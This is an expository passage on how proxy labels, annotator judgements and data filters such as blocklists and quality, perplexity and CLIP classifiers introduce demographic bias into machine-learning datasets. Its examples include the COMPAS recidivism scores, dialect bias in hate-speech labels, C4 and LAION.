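The program showed little racial bias, however, in predicting cost, which was its label. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The gap in health arose because Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as transport problems and inflexible jobs, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

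They then trained three new models on the same kind of inputs and changed only the label. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores, from the one-third of the data held back for testing.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
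| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found patients who were both expensive and ill, so a developer looking only at cost and illness could defend any of them. But Black patients made up nearly twice as large a share of the top group when the model was trained on chronic conditions as when it was trained on cost.

Doctors corrected little of this bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

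The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the inputs and the training process but switched to a label that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Cost had some justification as a label, because the scheme was partly meant to save money, and the ten most widely used programs of this kind were all being evaluated on how well they predicted cost. The better label, a count of chronic conditions, is also imperfect. It includes only diagnosed conditions, and people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the new label still understates their need.

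When no better label is available, leaving out some inputs may help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and one with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, no matter how many patients could be enrolled, and its selections also included more Black patients. The extra inputs, which covered demographics and past spending, had shifted the larger model's selections towards patients who would be expensive.

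Some inputs rise with the label but fall with the true outcome, or the reverse, among people who are otherwise alike. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that dropping such an input improves predictions of the true outcome, at least when the model's prediction is linear in that input. Neighbourhood can be an example in predictions of crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, since fewer are needed there to build up the same record, but is more likely to be arrested again. Checking whether an input fits this pattern requires some knowledge of the true outcome, so the researchers suggest measuring that outcome for a small sample or, failing that, testing a range of plausible assumptions.

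### Re-arrest in place of reoffending

The best-known dispute over a proxy label concerns COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, describes how its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Courts there used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, then checked 400 cases and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

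Court records show whether police made an arrest and prosecutors brought charges, not whether the person committed a crime. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, basing that definition on Northpointe's user guide. The table covers the Black and white defendants with two years of records, and "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
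|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Scored higher risk, among those not re-arrested (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low risk, among those re-arrested (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Re-arrested, among those scored higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

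ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe cited the last row to argue that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for both groups. ProPublica accepted that this might satisfy judges, who are the product's customers, but argued that the situation looks very different to defendants whom the program wrongly classifies as future criminals.

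According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), both sides were right, because they were measuring different things. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that connects their measures:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of higher-risk defendants whom the police re-arrest. For Black defendants, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't also have the same FPR and the same FNR unless the predictions are perfect. Chouldechova calculates that matching Black defendants' PPV and false positive rate to those of white defendants would raise Black defendants'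 false negative rate from 28% to about 70%. Developers can equalise both error rates instead, but then the re-arrest rate among higher-risk defendants will differ between the two groups.

The formula explains the conflict only if one accepts the base rates, which count arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova notes this, citing FBI figures for 2015 in which police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people recorded as "not re-arrested" may therefore have reoffended. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that COMPAS is a biased measure of reoffending, though not of re-arrest, because the police re-arrest Black people more often for reasons other than their conduct. They add that a larger sample would not fix this. In their view, a model that becomes less accurate at predicting re-arrest may predict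 crime no less accurately.

The direction of the error is less certain than this argument requires. There is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police discover largely through their own enforcement activity. But the pattern was different for violent crime in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), which compared arrests with the offences that police in 16 US states had recorded from 2007 to 2016, using cases with one offender and one victim. Police had arrested 56% of the white offenders and 42% of the Black offenders. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% and 44%) and robbery (36% and 19%), and small for rape (27% and 25%).

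Much of the difference came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 89% of the people recorded as committing simple assault were Black, and 26% of such assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% were Black, and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each area, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The data leave out unreported crimes, and the 16 states may not be typical. Still, the data suggest that for some violent crimes the arrest label could understate reoffending by Black defendants. COMPAS predicts any new misdemeanour or felony, and the label may understate their reoffending for some of these offences and overstate it for others, so a single adjustment for race cannot correct it.

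The dataset also has an ordinary processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica misapplied a cutoff date and so included too many people who had been re-arrested, which raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it inflates the share of defendants rated higher-risk who appear to reoffend, the measure that Northpointe relied on. Researchers have kept using the data to compare methods for making models fairer. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) does so while acknowledging that the dataset has been heavily criticized for its measurement errors and its distance from real criminal justice outcomes.

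### Dialect and hate-speech labels

Annotators label hate-speech datasets by reading posts and marking the offensive ones. Many are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. African American Language (AAL) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use, and some of its ordinary expressions sound rude to people who don't speak it.

In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that markers of African American Language (AAL) correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used datasets, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. Classifiers trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in AAL or by people who identified themselves as African American. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets.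 All the classifiers tended to label tweets in AAL as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

A classifier learns to use words typical of African American Language (AAL) as a shortcut for detecting offence. The same annotators labelled the training and held-out posts, so using this shortcut also raises its test score.

A difference in rates doesn't by itself prove that the labels are wrong, because the posts might differ in content as well as dialect. Sap and colleagues tested this by telling annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, which made them significantly less likely to mark it as offensive. The tweets were the same, so at least part of the gap came from how annotators had read them.

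It is less clear that dataset builders should do this routinely. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling annotators about dialect or race can sometimes strengthen their prejudices. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study by Sap and colleagues, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAL as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. Reminding such annotators who wrote a post might well make their ratings more biased.

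Choosing different annotators is not a simple fix either. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak AAL are over-represented on Amazon's crowd-work site, which is a reason to recruit more people who do. But it cites evidence that experts and crowd workers show similar biases. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, annotators' race made no difference to how they rated posts in AAL, so hiring by race would be a poor substitute for checking who understands the dialect.

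Developers can also try to correct the classifier instead of the labels. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, which here meant training a model to detect hate speech while penalising it for retaining information that would reveal dialect. This substantially reduced false alarms on AAL and hardly affected performance at detecting hate speech. A larger drop in measured performance would not necessarily have meant that the classifier was worse, because a classifier that stops reproducing annotators' bias scores lower on test labels that contain it.

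### Labels from language models

Developers can now have a language model assign the labels, which is cheaper than paying people and makes it practical to label far more examples. They usually check a sample of the model's labels against human ones, but this check has the same weakness as the test set in the worked example. If people wrongly mark 20% of harmless AAL posts as offensive and the model reproduces their labels exactly, agreement is 100% even though the model mislabels 20% of those posts.

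Asking a language model to label the same post several times doesn't help as much as asking several people. Suppose five annotators each mislabel a post 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Five answers from one model are likely to share mistakes. If the model also has a 20% error rate and all five answers are always wrong together, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Human annotators can share mistakes too, as when they all misread the same dialect, but a dataset builder can recruit someone who speaks it.

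Language models can also help find bad labels. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes an early attempt in which Zhou and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a few examples of posts rewritten from a Black-associated dialect into a white-associated one, then used its rewrites to correct labels. A change of dialect alone should not make a post more or less offensive, so if a post labeled offensive looks harmless after rewriting, the label is probably wrong. This method depends on the rewrite keeping the post's meaning. If the model mistakes a friendly phrase for an insult, it will rewrite it as an insult, and the wrong label will stay.

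When both labelling and review are automated, people have fewer chances to notice labelling errors. The automatic reviewer in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's dataset factory missed a fault in how the data were selected, and a reviewer that makes the same misreadings as the labelling model would be no better at catching bad labels.

### When annotators disagree

Most dataset builders settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which treats the minority's labels as mistakes. Some are mistakes, such as when an annotator takes a greeting in AAL for a threat, and someone who speaks the dialect can point out the error. But people who understand a post equally well may still have different standards. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, people with more traditional values were somewhat more likely to rate vulgar posts as offensive (a correlation of 0.25). *An Information Retrieval Approach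 to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* cites a study in which women were more likely than men to label posts about gender as sexist. It would be hard to show that either side in these cases had made an error.

One proposal is to keep every label and train the model on all of them. Suppose three of five annotators call a post offensive. Majority vote records a plain "offensive", and the loss $-\ln p$ then pushes the model's probability $p$ towards 1. With all five labels, the average loss on that post is

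$$-0.6\ln p-0.4\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=0.6$. The model learns that people are divided, and a platform could send such posts to a human moderator instead of deleting them automatically.

The 0.6 still depends on who the annotators were. Suppose 60% of people who don't speak AAL would call a post offensive, but only 10% of those who do. If nine in ten annotators don't speak it, 55% of the labels will be "offensive", while an evenly split pool would give 35%. Keeping all the labels doesn't correct this skew. Dataset builders also need to record relevant facts about each annotator, so that later users can reweight the labels or predict each group's judgement separately. This raises costs and creates a privacy risk for the annotators.

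Keeping all the labels also means keeping those of annotators who see nothing wrong with anti-Black language. Someone has to decide whether to treat their view as a legitimate difference of opinion or as bias that the dataset should exclude. A platform must also still either remove a post or leave it up. Using the majority vote settles these questions by default in favour of whichever group supplied the most annotators.

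## Filters that decide which text and images are kept

Programs rather than annotators select most of the text and images that large models learn from. These filters' mistakes are harder to notice than wrong labels because a wrongly removed document is missing from the training set and usually from the test set too.

### From web crawl to training set

Most large text datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Curators extract the text, keep the languages they want, remove duplicates, and discard junk, abuse and writing they consider poor. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes these steps for C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which comes from the April 2019 crawl. C4's rules drop lines that lack closing punctuation or have fewer than three words. They also drop whole documents that have fewer than five sentences, contain placeholder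 text or include any word on a blocklist.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the remaining text. The documents it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those it kept. A long document is more likely to contain a listed word, so such a rule tends to remove long documents whatever their subject.

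In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe a second version of the dataset that keeps nearly everything from 84 crawls, a total of 113 billion documents in five languages. It comes with 46 quality measures, including the share of words in capitals, the amount of repetition and the number of blocklist hits, so users can choose their own filtering thresholds.

### Blocklists and toxicity classifiers

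C4's blocklist is called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Its compilers wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where leaving out a word does little harm. C4's filter removes a whole document if the word "sex" appears in it even once.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents removed by the blocklist into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Among identity terms, those for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. In a hand check of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, and some discussed same-sex marriage. Most of the removals in that check were therefore as intended, but the error was large.

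The blocklist also affected dialects unequally. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places they came from. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classed as African American Language (AAL), 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. However, a later study of C4 found that the program makes many mistakes.

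A toxicity classifier scores a whole passage, so it can in principle take account of context. But it learns from labelled posts, so it can also learn the annotators' misreadings of African American Language. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared two such classifiers with two word lists, one of them the list of sexual terms used to filter C4. They ran all four on Common Crawl sentences and examined the 72,659 that at least one flagged.

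At least one filter had flagged each of these sentences. The sexual word list had flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people, 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men, and 99% of those mentioning Central Americans. The two toxicity classifiers flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of the Central American sentences, and the other word list, which contains slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, but among these four, the pattern appears mainly in the sexual word list. Because the percentages cover only sentences that some filter had already flagged, they don't measure the chance that an ordinary sentence about a transgender person would be removed. A larger share of pornography among the sentences about one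 group could also produce the same gap.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included extra cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure isn't the filters' general error rate. One toxicity classifier wrongly flagged a description of how to examine a wart, and all four filters wrongly passed an advertisement for cannabis sweets. A separate safety model found 2,948 sentences with toxic or stereotyped content that none of the four had flagged.

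### Language, quality and perplexity

C4 includes a document only if a language identifier gives at least a 99% probability that it is in English. This strict threshold can remove pages that mix languages or use a variety of English that was rare in the identifier's training data. Dodge and colleagues add that language identifiers work better for English than for other languages, so filtering for other languages is less reliable.

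A quality classifier needs an example of good writing. Curators choose a small reference collection, such as Wikipedia or books, and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. They then score every page and keep the highest-scoring fraction. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show, an ideal classifier of this kind gives a document $x$ the score

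$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities are how likely the document is in the reference collection and on the web. The score rewards text that is more common in the reference collection than elsewhere. Suppose a dialect accounts for 0.1% of the web but only 0.01% of the reference collection. A classifier that could see nothing but the dialect would score its documents 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.001), or 0.09, while a variety equally common in both would score 0.5. A real classifier uses many other features, and some of them may make up for the dialect.

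Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whose writing such a filter scores highest. They rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, with Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as examples of high-quality text, and used it to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher.

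Each effect was modest, but they added up. The average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. By the study's estimates, a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about nine points higher than one in a wholly rural county where 20% do, and quadrupling home values would add two more. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

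Subject matter had a larger effect on the filter's scores. Opinion pieces about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The filter did not distinguish reliable from unreliable news outlets. On essays from an English proficiency test, its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended mostly on which question the candidate had answered. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, non-fiction scored higher than poetry and plays. The "quality" score mostly measured how closely a text resembled Wikipedia and professional news in topic and style.

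A classifier can also fail despite high accuracy. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes building an Arabic language model, reports that two of its three quality classifiers had high accuracy on one test subset without correctly identifying any high-quality documents. This can happen when nearly all the documents in a test are poor, because a classifier that rejects everything is then nearly always right.

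Perplexity filters replace the classifier with a small language model, usually trained on Wikipedia, and discard the documents it predicts least accurately. The pipeline behind both versions of RedPajama sorts pages into a "head", "middle" and "tail" in order of rising perplexity. The curators of the first version discarded the tail. In the second version, the tail held 63.0 billion of the 87.5 billion English documents. Much of the tail may be junk, but some may be good writing in a dialect that is rare in the model's training data.

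### African American Language in twelve corpora

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured how much African American Language (AAL) remains in 12 open pre-training corpora. It used the same dialect program as Dodge and colleagues and counted a document as AAL if the program rated AAL as the most likely variety.

| Corpus | Documents classed as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
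| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| RedPajama, first version | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share in lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 is 200 times that in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, so comparing those two tests the filter more directly, and the share still differs about thirtyfold.

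These percentages are rough. Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics checked 1,054 of the texts from C4 and found features of AAL in fewer than half of them. They confirmed 45% of the texts to which the program gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. The true share of AAL could therefore be well below the figures in the table, although the program may also miss AAL in documents written mostly in another variety. Comparisons between corpora are reliable only if the program's errors are about equally common in each.

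The same weakness affects the finding that C4's blocklist removed 42% of AAL documents, since some of those may have been pages of names or lyrics. But Deas and colleagues also used a separate program that detects grammatical features of AAL, such as "he be driving" for a habitual action. Every feature it tracks was rarer after the blocklist was applied, so misclassified pages are unlikely to explain the whole loss.

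Of the filtered C4 texts in which the native speakers found AAL features, they thought 51% were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those did not look human-written, and others were from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell something. The annotators agreed well on this question (a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They rated 24.5% of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but their agreement was no better than chance, so the figure is a poor guide to how another group of speakers would judge the same texts. They rated 28.9% as inappropriate for a model to produce, again with low agreement. Both proportions were higher in the version of the corpus made without the blocklist, so the blocklist had removed some of the text it was meant to remove. It missed listed words that were misspelled or had letters replaced with asterisks.

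Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters on texts from RedPajama-v2, including language identifiers, toxicity and quality classifiers, perplexity models and language models asked to rate a page. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English, the variety common in US news and on Wikipedia. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so filters that do this don't always score African American Language lower.

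The result is suggestive, but the dialect program also chose these texts, keeping only those it rated at 80% or higher. If it was as unreliable on RedPajama-v2 as on C4, many of the "AAL" texts were lists of names, which a filter should reject. In a second test with known sources, 11 of the 16 filters favored transcripts of real AAL conversations over song lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts are scarce online, and Deas and colleagues suggest the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

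### CLIP scores for images and captions

Web captions are often useless ("image" or "blank") or written to attract search engines, so curators of image-text data need to know whether a caption fits its picture. They commonly use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with English captions. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between the image's list of numbers $u$ and the caption's list $v$:

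$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. During training, CLIP takes a batch of $N$ pairs and compares every image with every caption. The loss for image $i$ is

$$-\ln\frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau)}$$

This is the penalty $-\ln p$ again, where $p$ is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption out of $N$ captions. $\tau$ controls how sharply CLIP separates the captions, and a corresponding term applies the same penalty to choosing the right image for each caption. The similarities are therefore most reliable for the kinds of images and captions that were common in CLIP's training data.

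DataComp is a research benchmark for methods of selecting image-text pairs from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs. Its standard CLIP filter keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and text are most similar according to CLIP, which for one version of the model means a score of at least 0.243. LAION, the collection used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, used fixed thresholds of 0.28 or 0.3. OpenAI, which made CLIP, had stated that any deployed use of the model was out of scope.

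Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied DataComp's rule to a version of CommonPool with 12.8 million image-caption pairs and compared the 3.84 million it kept with the full set. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Pairs from websites in Western countries passed more often than those from elsewhere, and stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category. Captions containing "career" or "technology" passed more often if they also mentioned men than if they mentioned women.

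English captions made up 35.5% of the pool and passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% for all captions, which would raise their share to about 57% after filtering. A filter trained on English captions would almost inevitably favor them, but LAION's makers also used CLIP to select data for what they presented as a resource for less-used languages. Among English captions alone, Hong and colleagues found a smaller gap between Western and other countries, though it did not always disappear.

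Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-analysis software to label the gender of people in the pictures. It found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 images, and labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female. Images labelled male passed the filter 3.8 percentage points more often than those labelled female, which raised the surplus to 63.9%. A second method, based on CLIP's own numbers, gave a smaller male surplus that also rose after filtering, from 26% to 39%.

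Hong and colleagues use the term *exclusion amplification* for this effect, in which the filter removes already scarce groups at higher rates and makes them scarcer still. The filter often did this, but not always. Within age groups, women over about 20 were rarer than men and passed less often, while girls were more common than boys and passed more often. Race did not follow the pattern. Images classed as white made up 67% of the total, but those classed as Black and Latino passed at higher rates, and those classed as Asian passed at the lowest rate.

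A program guessed all these group labels, and the audit does not show that CLIP rejects a picture because of who is in it. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions. CLIP may also give higher scores to pairs that resemble its training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this because the data is not public.

### How losses multiply

Pipelines apply several filters in sequence, so moderate differences in pass rates can compound into a large one. Suppose a crawl has a million documents, 10% of them from Group B. A blocklist keeps 94% of Group A's documents and 58% of Group B's, about the rates that Dodge and colleagues measured for White-aligned English and African American Language (AAL). A quality classifier then keeps 30% of Group A's remaining documents and 20% of Group B's. Group B's share of the documents falls from 10% to about 4.4%.

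| | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10.0% |
| After the blocklist | 846,000 | 58,000 | 6.4% |
| After the quality classifier | 253,800 | 11,600 | 4.4% |

Each filter multiplies the ratio of Group B to Group A by Group B's pass rate divided by Group A's, which is 0.58/0.94 for the first filter and 0.20/0.30 for the second. Together the filters cut the ratio by more than half, though neither would do so alone.

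To calculate how much text two filters remove together, the second filter's pass rate must be measured on documents that passed the first. If both filters remove many of the same documents, the second has fewer left to remove, so multiplying pass rates measured separately on the raw crawl will overstate the loss. The order of the filters doesn't change the final dataset if each applies a fixed rule to each document. Order can matter when a filter keeps a set percentage, as DataComp's does, because the cutoff then depends on which documents remain.

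### Better data by whose measure

Nobody in this debate proposes training on the raw web, much of which is menus, spam, duplicated notices and pornography. Filtering can also raise test scores. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on subsets of a web corpus, and accuracy on school science questions generally improved as the selection became stricter. In another experiment, they used a quality classifier to build a large "good" dataset, then filtered again with that dataset as the reference. Training on the second selection gave 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for the first. A 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, cited by Stranisci and colleagues, found that removing toxic text makes models produce less of it but lowers benchmark scores. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* accepts that model-based selection may lose a little useful text, because it removes far more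 that is noisy or poor.

The usual reply is that what counts as useful data depends on the benchmarks. Hong and colleagues note that DataComp's tests mostly measure object recognition and image retrieval, so a filter can discard pictures of a demographic group without lowering the benchmark score. Deas and colleagues make the same argument about language benchmarks, which probably contain little African American Language (AAL). In their 2026 survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues give quality filters as an example of how developers' values can enter a system without being stated.

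Nait Saada and colleagues studied quality classifiers, which select text using a reference collection of "good" text. They found that, for most reference collections, very strict selection made models worse at predicting the collection itself, even as benchmark accuracy rose. The classifier had favoured the part of the collection least like the ordinary web, which happened to resemble the benchmarks. They conclude that such filters should be seen only as a way to fit the benchmarks better.

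Weber and colleagues' results show that filtering can have drawbacks. They trained 468-million-parameter models on differently filtered versions of one crawl and measured average benchmark accuracy and perplexity on Paloma, a collection of text from many kinds of source.

| Filtering | Benchmark accuracy (higher is better) | Perplexity on Paloma (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 31.1 |
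| Near-duplicates removed, rules against repetitive or unnatural text | 37.6% | 34.5 |
| Near-duplicates removed, C4's rules | 36.8% | 56.9 |

Both filtered versions did slightly better on the benchmarks but worse on Paloma, which covers text from a wide range of domains. Filtering with C4's rules added 0.4 points on the benchmarks but raised perplexity on Paloma by more than 80%. Weber and colleagues attribute the unfiltered version's low perplexity at least partly to Paloma's range of domains. The models are tiny by current standards, and perplexity may rise less in larger ones.

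It is less certain how much the removed text would have helped the people it came from. The audits of C4, the school newspapers, the 12 corpora and DataComp counted what filters removed or marked down, but did not compare how well models trained with and without it served each group. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues in which similar filtering made models worse for the affected community. That fits the earlier evidence that scarcity harmed rare groups most when the same input meant something different for them. Dialect is a clear case, because a filter that removes most of the AAL in a corpus leaves a model few examples from which to learn what AAL expressions mean.

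## How associations in text and images become model associations

A model learns which things go together from the text and images that remain after filtering. Some of these associations are ordinary knowledge and some are stereotypes, and nothing in the data marks which are which.

### Co-occurrence and PMI

Two words co-occur when they appear near each other, for example in the same passage. Raw counts of this are hard to interpret, because common words appear alongside everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

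$$\text{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Take an invented corpus of a million passages, in which "she" appears in 100,000, "he" in 200,000, "nurse" in 2,000 and "engineer" in 4,000.

| Pair | Passages with both | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 600 | 200 | 1.58 |
| nurse, he | 200 | 400 | −1 |
| engineer, she | 200 | 400 | −1 |
| engineer, he | 1,600 | 800 | 1 |

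A PMI of 0 means the pair appears as often as expected by chance, and each additional point means it is twice as common relative to chance. The first two rows differ by 2.58 points, so "nurse" is six times as likely to appear with "she" as with "he", after adjusting for "he" being the more common word. PMI is unreliable for rare words. If we would expect 0.1 passages by chance and the corpus contains one, that single passage gives a PMI of 3.3, higher than anything in the table.

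### Why training picks up stereotypes

Suppose that in the corpus, the words "the nurse said that" are followed by "she" in 75% of cases and "he" in 25%. As with posts on which annotators disagree, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares. A model that matches them has an average loss of 0.56 on that word, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each pronoun a probability of 50%. Training therefore moves the model towards the corpus proportions. The same process teaches the model that nurses work in hospitals.

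An image-text model such as CLIP learns something very close to PMI itself. When it picks an image's caption out of a batch, a caption that suits many images could easily be there by accident, so the odds that caption $c$ belongs to image $x$ are proportional to $P(c\mid x)/P(c)$. The loss is lowest when the model's scores reproduce those odds:

$$\frac{\cos(x,c)}{\tau}\approx\ln\frac{P(x,c)}{P(x)\,P(c)}+\text{constant}$$

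The right-hand side is the PMI of the picture and the caption, apart from the constant and the base of the logarithm. A real model only approximates this relationship. But if captions containing "nurse" accompany pictures of women more often than by chance, placing pictures of women closer to the word "nurse" lowers the loss.

### Who appears in LAION-400M, and with which words

To test whether models inherit these proportions, researchers need to know who is in the training images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) annotates the people in a public collection of 400 million captioned images, of which the researchers could still download about 376 million.

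A program for detecting people drew 277 million boxes. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human ones below that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. One person checked the program's results on 200 images and found 82.5% correct. In 10%, a box surrounded something that was not a person, and in 7.5% the program had missed someone.

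Girrbach and colleagues had three image-reading language models each classify 3 million boxes by perceived gender, as male, female, mixed or unclear. They kept 100,000 images, nearly all of them cases where the three models agreed, and used them to train a smaller classifier that labelled everything else. It was 97.2% accurate on held-out images, but this overstates its accuracy because the three models had also agreed on most of those images. As a better check, two people labelled 648 images themselves. No image was labelled male by one of the three and female by another, though the people and the classifier sometimes disagreed about whether an image was too unclear to label.

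Labels for race and ethnicity were much less reliable. The classifier's agreement with the two people averaged a kappa of 0.64, but the people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.65. All these labels record how someone looks to an observer rather than how they identify.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. About 28% showed people labelled White, roughly four times as many as showed Black people, the next largest group. In more than half of the boxes, the person's race or ethnicity was unclear.

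Girrbach and colleagues then took every image whose caption contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole collection. Men's share was 57% higher. The share of people labelled Black was 51% higher, and that of people labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times the usual level. The shares of people labelled Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian were 13% to 20% higher, while those of people labelled White and East Asian were 22% lower. Excluding neutral captions, 33% of captions for men were negative in tone, compared with 21% for women.

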